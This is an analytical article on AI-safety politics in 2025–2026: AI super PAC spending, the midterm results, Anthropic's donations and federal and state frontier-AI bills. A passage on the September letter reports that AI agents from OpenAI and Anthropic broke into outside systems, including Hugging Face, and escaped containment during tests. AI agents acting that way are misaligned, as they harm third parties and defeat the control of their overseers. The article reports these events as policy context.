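Sociologists call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. It may help moderates by drawing attention to the cause and making their demands look reasonable, or it may turn the public against the whole movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that both happen. As an example of the benefit, she cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with raising the issue's profile, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. A case study like this cannot show what those groups would have achieved without the blockades.

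Leicht accepted that radicals can help, but only if the public can tell them apart from the moderates. He doubted that it could in AI safety, where the groups share donors, staff and ideas. When clips surfaced of Sherman saying that people should burn down AI labs, the Center for AI Safety, which had hired him about two weeks earlier, quickly parted ways with him. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

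Violence is the greatest danger to the moderates, because even one attack lets opponents associate peaceful groups with it. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer argued that political organizing gives frightened people a better outlet, and pointed out that decades of dire warnings about the climate had not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives.

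In experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). Radical demands alone did not have this effect. PauseAI and ControlAI make radical demands by lawful means, so groups that want transparency laws may gain less from the contrast than the history of other movements would suggest.

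## Super PACs on AI regulation, 2024–2026

Until 2025, AI safety groups mostly tried to persuade officials already in office. In the 2026 elections, the groups and the AI industry also spent tens of millions of dollars to influence the results. Supporters of AI safety had announced a small super PAC in March 2024, but the industry formed the first large one focused on AI.

### Leading the Future

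The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025, soon after the Senate voted down a ban on state AI laws. It had about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) records that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

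The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. The network copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want rules the industry opposes, and giving money to friendly candidates in both parties.

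A super PAC that punishes one candidate may influence many others. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political money, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major purpose of AI super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. If the message works, a super PAC needs to spend heavily in only a few races. Spending reports will not show whether candidates in other races decided to say nothing about AI as a result.

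Leading the Future denied that it opposed all regulation. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that the group supported New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans. Yet it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the act in the state assembly. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the governor had removed the act's strictest provision before signing it.

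### Public First Action and its three super PACs

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its founders, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, were already active in AI policy. Carson runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Stewart's firm had lobbied for the AI Policy Network.

Public First Action is at the center of the network. As a 501(c)(4), it does not have to name its donors. It passes money to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First can support either. Donors can also give to the super PACs directly. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported that $20 million of the $80 million had arrived in ten days, which the organizers attributed to anger at the industry's super PACs.

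Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). The company barred the group from using its donations to influence elections. That restriction did not cover personal donations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PACs.

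| Kind of gift | Does the public learn who gave it? | Can it pay for election advertising? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift to Public First Action | Only if the donor or the group chooses to reveal it | Yes, through the super PACs |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | Yes, because Anthropic announced them | No |
| Direct gift to one of the super PACs | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's donation may still increase the network's election spending, even though the company restricts how that money is used. Suppose a 501(c)(4) has $10 million in unrestricted gifts and needs $6 million for staff, polling and lobbying, which leaves $4 million for its super PACs. If a company then gives it $6 million that it cannot use for elections, the group can pay its running costs from that gift and send the whole $10 million to the super PACs. Election spending rises by $6 million without breaking the restriction.

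This would not happen if the group spent the new money on work it would not otherwise have done. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). If Anthropic's gifts made that project possible, they may have added little to election spending. The group's published donations do not show whether this was the case.

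### The criticism of undisclosed donors

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized Public First Action for hiding the source of at least $5.5 million, the amount it had sent to its super PACs by then. The money must have come from donors other than Anthropic, which had barred the use of its gift for elections. The super PACs' reports listed only Public First Action. Transformer found the secrecy ironic because the group's website put "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues.

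Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had given $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs to counteract the AI industry's political spending, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard." It is standard in Washington, but voters still don't know who paid for the advertisements. Transformer acknowledged that transparency about AI models and transparency about donors serve different purposes. The first lets outsiders check whether a model is dangerous, and the second guards against corruption.

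At the time, Leading the Future's election money was easier to trace. The super PAC also funded a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, but because the money flowed from the super PAC to the nonprofit, the public could still see who had paid for the election spending. Even so, the donor names in its reports could mislead. The Brockmans gave as individuals, which allowed OpenAI to say it was staying out of the midterms. The AI company Perplexity cannot legally give to super PACs because it is a federal contractor, but according to Transformer, Leading the Future received $100,000 from Perplex AI, a legally separate company.

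Donor anonymity matters more in this network than in most because it is natural to suspect that Public First serves Anthropic. Although voters can see that Anthropic's own gifts came with a restriction, they cannot check whether people who own Anthropic stock gave some of the $5.5 million.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The two networks' most expensive contest was over the Manhattan seat of Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Bores was one of several Democrats running in the June 23 primary. Leading the Future made him its top target, and Public First spent heavily to defend him.

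Sledge found that the two networks had spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the year's primaries. WYSU (2026) reported more than $23 million from groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which fits Stan's figures of about $15 million for Bores and $8.1 million against him. Smaller groups may account for part of the difference, such as Dream NYC, a super PAC funded by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. A watchdog group said Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

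According to Stan's figures, Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. But he finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly.

Leading the Future had removed Bores, its main target, but the winner, Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. The industry's super PACs largely left him alone. If the aim was to keep someone with Bores's views out of Congress, spending $8 million achieved very little. It may have been more effective as a warning to other politicians, though a confusing one, since the winner had backed the same law.

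The result is also weak evidence of whether the advertisements changed votes. Fortune (2026) noted that Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. WYSU reported that the advertising seemed mainly to make Bores better known in a crowded field. Some attacks may therefore have helped him, since they also let him tell voters that a few very rich people wanted to make an example of him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also found no sign that candidates would now avoid AI safety as an issue.

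### New groups and a quieter fall

Leading the Future's threats also drew donors to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, said he began giving after seeing the network's early fundraising. He remembered how much the crypto industry's money had influenced candidates in 2024. The possibility that politicians "feel like they can't say anything" motivated him to step in, he told Curi (2026) in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Other donors told her much the same, and said that neither party loyalty nor a particular policy was their main reason.

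AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by October, according to an analysis given to Curi. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. The total also included Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and 501(c)(4), partly from technology workers.

Guardrails Alliance was less interested in bipartisan support than Public First was. Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, saw AI as an issue on which Democrats should boldly oppose the Trump administration. The group wanted to make AI industry money a political liability for any candidate who took it. It also opposed some Democrats, and other Democrats warned that this could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate AI.

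Gage calls Guardrails Alliance and a similar super PAC, Tomorrow Together, "AI populists". They object mainly to who controls AI, and she distinguishes them from groups that fear AI itself could be catastrophic. Many news reports count both kinds as "pro-safety", which makes the safety movement look larger than if they counted only groups mainly concerned with catastrophe.

The industry's network became more cautious after the summer. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million to each of its two party arms. Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October that political spending on AI was plainly failing.

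By late October the two main networks had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, and Sledge calculated that 5 percent of their direct spending for the year had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their area.

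The industry may also have chosen safe seats for reasons other than unpopularity. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that the industry might simply want "a few friends in Congress" who could block regulation. Members in safe seats suit that purpose because they tend to stay in Congress for a long time.

### How much each side spent

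No single total covers all of this money, partly because the counts measure different things.

| Count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center, September | More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits |
| Curi, October | $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors |
| Rouhandeh, October | More than $29 million | Direct spending on candidates by pro-AI groups |
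| White, November | $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| Gage, November | $72.3 million | $27.9 million by industry-backed super PACs and $44.4 million by those favoring regulation |

Campaign Legal Center's total is the largest because it counts money given to the groups, including some they had not spent or did not intend for elections. It also counts both Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future as part of the AI industry, so the total combines money from opposite sides of the Bores race. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that by August, AI super PACs had raised $107 million for federal races but spent $55.5 million.

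By Gage's figures, the side favoring regulation outspent the industry's side by about 1.6 to one. About a third of the pro-regulation side's $44.4 million went to Alex Bores's losing campaign, by Stan's figure for that race. The totals omit most of what each side's nonprofits spent on ads about issues rather than candidates. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, thought direct spending was probably only "the tip of the iceberg."

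Rouhandeh found that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats.

### The general election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported the next morning that they had taken at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans. Three days after the election, Gage put the House gains at more than 40 seats.

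Leading the Future's largest general-election effort was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The table gives the results Gage lists for the main groups.

| Group | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (supported) | Jared Moskowitz in Florida, and candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina |
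| Public First, Democrats (supported) | Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, Scott Wiener in California | None |
| Public First, Republicans (supported) | Pete Ricketts in Nebraska | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama, Scott Singer in Florida |
| Tomorrow Together (opposed) | None | Six Republicans, including Senators Jon Husted and Roger Marshall |
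| Guardrails Alliance (opposed) | None | Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat |

Wiener, who had written both SB 1047 and SB 53, was probably the most important of these winners for the safety groups. He will be able to propose similar rules in Congress.

The results by party were more awkward for Public First. It had tried to win allies in both parties, but four of the five Republicans on Gage's list lost. In Florida's 25th district, Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, defeated Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. One reader of Transformer's article on Public First had already complained that the group was supporting Republicans with no real commitment to AI safety. Leading the Future had argued that a law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. After the election, that is still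 a good argument for working with Republicans, whichever law one wants.

Carson said of Public First, "We showed our might." Both networks promised to continue. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left and said it was planning for several elections.

### Why winning does not prove that the money worked

A super PAC can improve its win rate by choosing easy races. Fairshake reported that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

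An AI super PAC network's win rate could overstate its influence in the same way. Suppose a network supports 40 candidates, and the 37 in safe seats win while the three in competitive races lose. It can still report that more than 92 percent of its candidates won, although its money may not have changed any result.

A perfect record against candidates can mislead in a similar way. Gage gives Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together a combined record of 11 for 11. Both groups opposed Husted, so the 11 results concern ten people, nine of them Republicans running in a very bad year for Republicans. If each of the nine had an 80 percent chance of losing without the advertising, and the races were independent, all nine would lose 13 percent of the time (0.8⁹). If the advertising raised each candidate's chance of losing to 85 percent, all nine would lose 23 percent of the time. Effective advertising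 would therefore less than double the chance of nine defeats, so the defeats would be weak evidence that it worked. The real evidence is even weaker because a national swing moves many races together.

Crypto spending also makes the results harder to interpret. Crypto super PACs spent $64 million trying to save Husted's seat, so his defeat shows mainly that heavy spending can fail. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, but that figure includes both AI and crypto groups, and most of the losing money came from crypto.

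A better test would compare candidates targeted by AI groups with similar candidates in similar districts whom the groups ignored. If the targeted candidates did worse than the polls and the national swing predicted, the advertising probably had some effect. The result could still mislead, because groups may choose targets who are already in trouble for reasons not yet reflected in the polls.

Some evidence suggests that AI itself mattered to voters. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or decisive influence on their choice, and voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. However, *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, cautioned that more voters had named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, and that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear. This caution is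 more convincing because the Center had good reason to celebrate the results. Concern about data centers also differs from concern about catastrophe, so a member of Congress who learned from these results to oppose data centers might still have no view on safety tests.

Losing elections can nonetheless reduce an industry's power. White argued that much of crypto super PACs' influence in Congress came from legislators' fear of them, and that the defeats had weakened that fear. If the same is true of AI super PACs, legislators who kept quiet about regulation in 2025 may be more willing to support it in 2027, whether or not the money on either side changed any votes.

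### Anthropic as a donor and a target

Anthropic, which builds the kind of AI that many safety groups want to restrain or stop, gave $40 million to Public First Action and was its largest publicly known donor. ARI refuses corporate money, but its president, Carson, helped found Public First Action.

A week after the election, Hiscott and Hendrycks described a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade all AI developers to stop advancing their systems or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety took a position against Anthropic by organizing a statement that called it "not a safe AI company," as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's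 decision to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic made that decision in February, the same month it first donated to Public First Action.

The gifts do not refute the statement, since a company can support good laws and still build something dangerous. The disagreement is mostly about what would happen if Anthropic held back. If its competitors would build the same systems anyway, with less care, a cautious leading company can do some good by testing its models and lobbying for rules that bind everyone. If the race itself is the main danger, another strong competitor makes it worse, and $40 million for advocacy does little to offset that harm.

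The gifts also do not show how much regulation Anthropic would accept. Public First Action campaigns for transparency and stronger oversight, and Anthropic had already endorsed a transparency law in California. Leading the Future's donors evidently thought such rules worth opposing in at least one race, so Anthropic was funding something its rivals did not want. But Anthropic would have much more to lose from a pause or a ban than from these rules.

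By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026). The signers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the total does not show how many safety advocates would turn down Anthropic's money.

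## 2026: bills in Congress and in more states

While the super PACs fought over the congressional elections, AI safety groups lobbied the current Congress for tougher rules. At the start of 2026, their main legal successes were the transparency laws in California and New York, which let companies write their own safety plans. By September, the groups wanted the federal government to set the standards and refused to give up the state laws in return.

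### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Like SB 53, it would have made developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It was stricter in other ways. The leading companies would have needed audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A developer could also have owed up to $1 million for each day it broke the rules, while SB 53 capped the penalty at $1 million per violation.

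In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Trahan's office said the bill would turn the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal standards, which state attorneys general could enforce.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from dealing with new harms while Congress stalled. ARI had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts that week that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

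A year earlier, while fighting the moratorium, Carson had said there was room to debate overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework. The draft came fairly close to that, but its critics argued that it would override more state laws in practice than the text suggested. Developing a model is hard to separate from using it. For example, if a state required companies to train chatbots not to encourage suicide, a court might treat that as a rule about development.

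Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption of state laws before introducing the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*, the bill would stop states from imposing substantive duties on developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would also give the federal government authority over pausing AI development. The change helped groups focused on children or consumers by leaving more of their laws alone, but it did much less for AI safety groups because the laws they cared about most were still at risk.

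### The September 16 letter

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' systems during the companies' own tests. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction.

Safety advocates used these events to get senators' attention and argue that voluntary measures had failed. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, described plans for Senator Bernie Sanders to host a closed-door briefing for lawmakers. The speakers were to include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology also led a letter asking the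 White House to publish the terms of its voluntary reviews of frontier models. The administration had described those terms only to a handful of technology companies.

The most ambitious demands came on September 16, in a letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. Twenty organizations and five individuals signed it. They called the following three provisions the minimum for any federal law:

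- binding safety standards for advanced AI, which the government would set and enforce
- mandatory evaluations of advanced models and their development by independent experts
- a federal "floor" that would let states keep and pass stricter laws

The signers argued that the summer's incidents showed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." They wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency let companies choose what to disclose.

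The incidents support part of this argument well, because the agents escaped during tests and a law that covered only products on sale would have missed them. But the incidents do not show that more evaluations would have prevented the break-ins, which happened during evaluations. A testing law would also need rules for containing models during tests. A break-in at a technology company is far less severe than human extinction, so the claim about existential risk depends on further arguments about what more capable systems could do.

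Four of the organizations that signed the letter had made well-documented requests in 2023 and early 2024. The Future of Life Institute and Encode had asked for federal licensing. The binding standard in the letter was a weaker demand, because companies can comply with a standard without getting permission for each release. It was still much stronger than what the other two had requested. ARI had first proposed a board to oversee AI auditors and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's top request had concerned chip factories.

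Support for binding federal rules had also become much broader. Only two organizations signed the 2023 licensing letter. Fewer than half of the 20 signers in 2026 worked mainly on AI safety, and the others included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed as an individual, although his organization wants a worldwide halt. The demand to protect state laws was new, because no state had a frontier AI law in 2023.

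### The Senate negotiations

Senators were already working on a bill. On July 30, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said she and Majority Leader John Thune would advance one "immediately" after the August recess, Whitford (2026) reported for MLex. They worked with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and led the Senate's 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws.

The negotiators did not publish a text, but congressional aides and others described the bill to Reuters. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most capable models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters,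 2026) described another idea, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. The bill would also override state AI laws.

| | Who would set the safety rules | Who would check the models | State frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition letter, September | The government | Independent evaluators | Stay in force |
| House draft, June | Each developer, in a published plan | Outside auditors, twice a year | Overridden for three years |
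| Senate draft, September | Congress, through a duty of care, with a government power to block releases | In dispute | Overridden |

The power to block a release was stronger than anything in California's or New York's law, and much closer to the licensing that some groups had wanted in 2023. Its value would depend on who tested the models, because a government that relied on companies' own tests would seldom find a reason to block a release.

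OpenAI supported the talks more than any other company did. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote on September 9 that it was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and the company emailed congressional offices the same day. This request went further than the federal bills OpenAI had supported in 2024 as an alternative to SB 1047. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. Along with the mandatory requirements, Lehane's plan included "industry-led standards," which helps explain that fear.

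Anthropic also had objections. It wanted the bill to require public disclosures about risks but opposed giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek or issue injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a brief summary of reporting by Punchbowl News. The company had taken a similar position on SB 1047. If Newsquawk's summary is right, Anthropic, the largest known donor to Public First Action, opposed one of the strongest powers in the bill.

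Senators also disagreed. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations and voiced concerns publicly, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on their own bill, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). President Trump saw no role for Congress. Thune disagreed about frontier models, saying "guardrails there make sense to me," as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (2026). Nine days later, Thune told Axios that Trump was "not really dug in," according to Kight's *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (2026).

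On September 10 the senators seemed ready to introduce a bill within a week. By September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

On October 7 Cantwell published a framework that matched the letter's first two demands. NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside experts would test those models continuously. Independent auditors would check that companies complied. Her position had hardened since earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But the framework had no legislative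 text, and her staff had not decided what the penalties would be.

Congress had still passed no binding rules for frontier AI by early December. Smith and two co-authors wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the new Democratic majorities might bring a federal standard. Cantwell could lead the Commerce Committee from January, but a bill would normally still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

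### A safety caucus in the House

Twenty-six members of the House announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. Smalley reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) that seven of them were Republicans. The caucus's chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. In their announcement, they cited the summer's break-ins as a reason for Congress to understand these risks better.

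The caucus plans to promote bipartisan bills and to arrange quick briefings for members from developers, officials and independent experts after a security incident. It also wants to help members who are not on the committees that handle AI. As an informal group, it cannot send a bill to the House floor, so its influence will depend on persuading other members. Seven Republicans is a notable number when the White House opposes regulation, but it is a small share of House Republicans.

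Democrats Bill Foster and Ted Lieu were promoting a more powerful body, a select committee on AI that could issue subpoenas, although Democrats on existing committees might resist losing some of their authority. In 2024 Lieu had wanted to know the specific threat before writing a law, but by September 2026 he was calling for a federal law that required a "kill switch" for AI systems. The summer's incidents gave him the kind of concrete examples he had asked for, which lobbyists could not have supplied on their own.

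### Illinois's audit rule and California's new laws

States continued to pass laws while Congress negotiated. In July 2026 Illinois adopted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

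Illinois will have an independent auditor check whether a company follows its safety plan. Under a transparency law without audits, outsiders can read the plan but have to trust the company's account of whether it does. Safety advocates had failed to get an audit rule in California, although SB 1047 and an early draft of SB 53 had both included one.

Audits also require competent auditors who do not depend too heavily on the companies they inspect. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills in 2026 to address this. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Illinois's audits will begin a year before the deadline for California's register. If Congress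 passed the FRONTIER Act first, Illinois's audits might never begin, because auditing is one of the subjects the bill would bar states from regulating.

ARI, which had focused mostly on Washington, also created a branch to work in all 50 states. Its staff will look for new AI bills, advise the legislators writing them and promote rules for frontier AI. Carson said the states could "no longer be treated as a secondary front," because the industry was already investing heavily in them.

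### Encode and the Secure AI Project in Republican-led states

Encode and the Secure AI Project had begun working in Republican-led states earlier in the year. These states matter especially in the fight over preemption because a Republican senator has a reason to defend an AI safety law in their own state, as Marsha Blackburn did with Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) traced the two groups' work in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. In early January they hired lobbyists from the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other, and by mid-March they had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state. On January 15 a Republican introduced a bill they supported, which would require companies running AI chatbots to publish safety plans and manage their risks. The groups also registered lobbyists in Utah and Tennessee before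 Republicans there introduced similar bills.

In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to Representative Doug Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced his bill. It also paid for a poll that found broad support and cited the results in mass text messages urging voters to contact their legislators. In Tennessee, the two groups ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which relied heavily on another commissioned poll.

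The newspaper mainly objected that groups with ties to the left were setting Republican states against a Republican president. It noted that Encode's funders included the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire, and that several Encode employees had worked for Democrats or left-of-center organizations. The Secure AI Project's leader, Nick Beckstead, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, gives heavily to Democrats.

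Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, answered that the group is nonpartisan and works with officials from both parties. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said it supports legislators from both parties. He added that the public overwhelmingly favors "responsible guardrails" in every state where the group works, which he thought was probably why so many officials had approached it.

The donors' politics are weak evidence of whether the bills are good, and Republican legislators chose to introduce them. Hiring a lobbyist before a bill appears is also normal, since outsiders can most easily influence the text then. The timing of the gift to Fiefia, however, makes it hard to dismiss the suspicion that the money influenced him. It does not show that the money did, because a group would naturally support a candidate who already planned such a bill. Voters also cannot judge the Secure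 AI Project's independence, because it does not publish its donors.

### Anton Leicht's criticism of the alliance

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, who had argued in 2025 against building a popular movement for AI safety, thought the groups had handled the June draft badly. Leicht argued in *The Flood* that the draft offered real gains, including a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, better enforcement and more money for the government's AI standards center. ARI's advertisements ignored these gains and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

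Leicht thought the groups were betting that Congress would offer them better terms later, as the public paid more attention to AI and more states passed laws. He thought they were also betting on the alliance that had defeated the moratorium, which ranged from progressive Democrats to right-wing populists. Such an alliance can easily block a bill that its members dislike for different reasons, but it has more trouble agreeing on a deal that requires some members to give something up. Most members, such as unions and child-safety groups, would gain little if Congress overrode state laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

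He admitted that he liked the draft, that neither bet was unreasonable, and that the bill would probably have failed anyway. He worried more about the next politician who wanted to offer a compromise, who had now seen ARI run advertisements against Trahan. He proposed that donors support many more groups with different politics, so that some could accept a deal that others refused. He wanted this to happen before employees of AI companies became rich from stock market listings and gave their money to the same few organizations. However, opponents could also use these divisions, because if even one safety group endorsed a weak bill, its sponsors could cite that as proof that the bill was strong enough.

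The September letter gives Leicht's claim some support. Twenty very different organizations agreed that they wanted binding standards and independent evaluations. But they offered no concession on state laws, insisting that states remain free to go beyond federal rules even though the Senate draft included a power to block dangerous models. Cruz wanted a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws," so the letter left little room for a compromise with him.

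The collapse of the Senate talks is weaker evidence. Trump opposed legislation, the negotiators could not agree on who should test the models, and Anthropic reportedly objected to one of the government's main powers. Any of these problems could have delayed the bill even if the alliance had said nothing.

The groups' bet that delay would help them also looked better in December than in June. The House draft had left developers to write their own safety plans. By September senators were considering a power to block releases, and by October Cantwell wanted government standards and continuous testing. The Democrats' victory then improved her chances of writing the bill. The break-ins probably contributed more to these changes than the groups' strategy did, and none of the proposals had become law.

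Whether the groups should refuse a deal depends on what happens if no better one arrives. Suppose the existing state laws are worth 30 units of safety, the deal on offer 50, and a better deal later 80. If the state laws stay in force whenever the groups fail to get the better deal, they should hold out when the chance of getting it is above 40 percent, because 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. If there is also an overall 20 percent chance that Congress later overrides the state laws and replaces them with nothing, the chance of the better deal must be above 52 percent.

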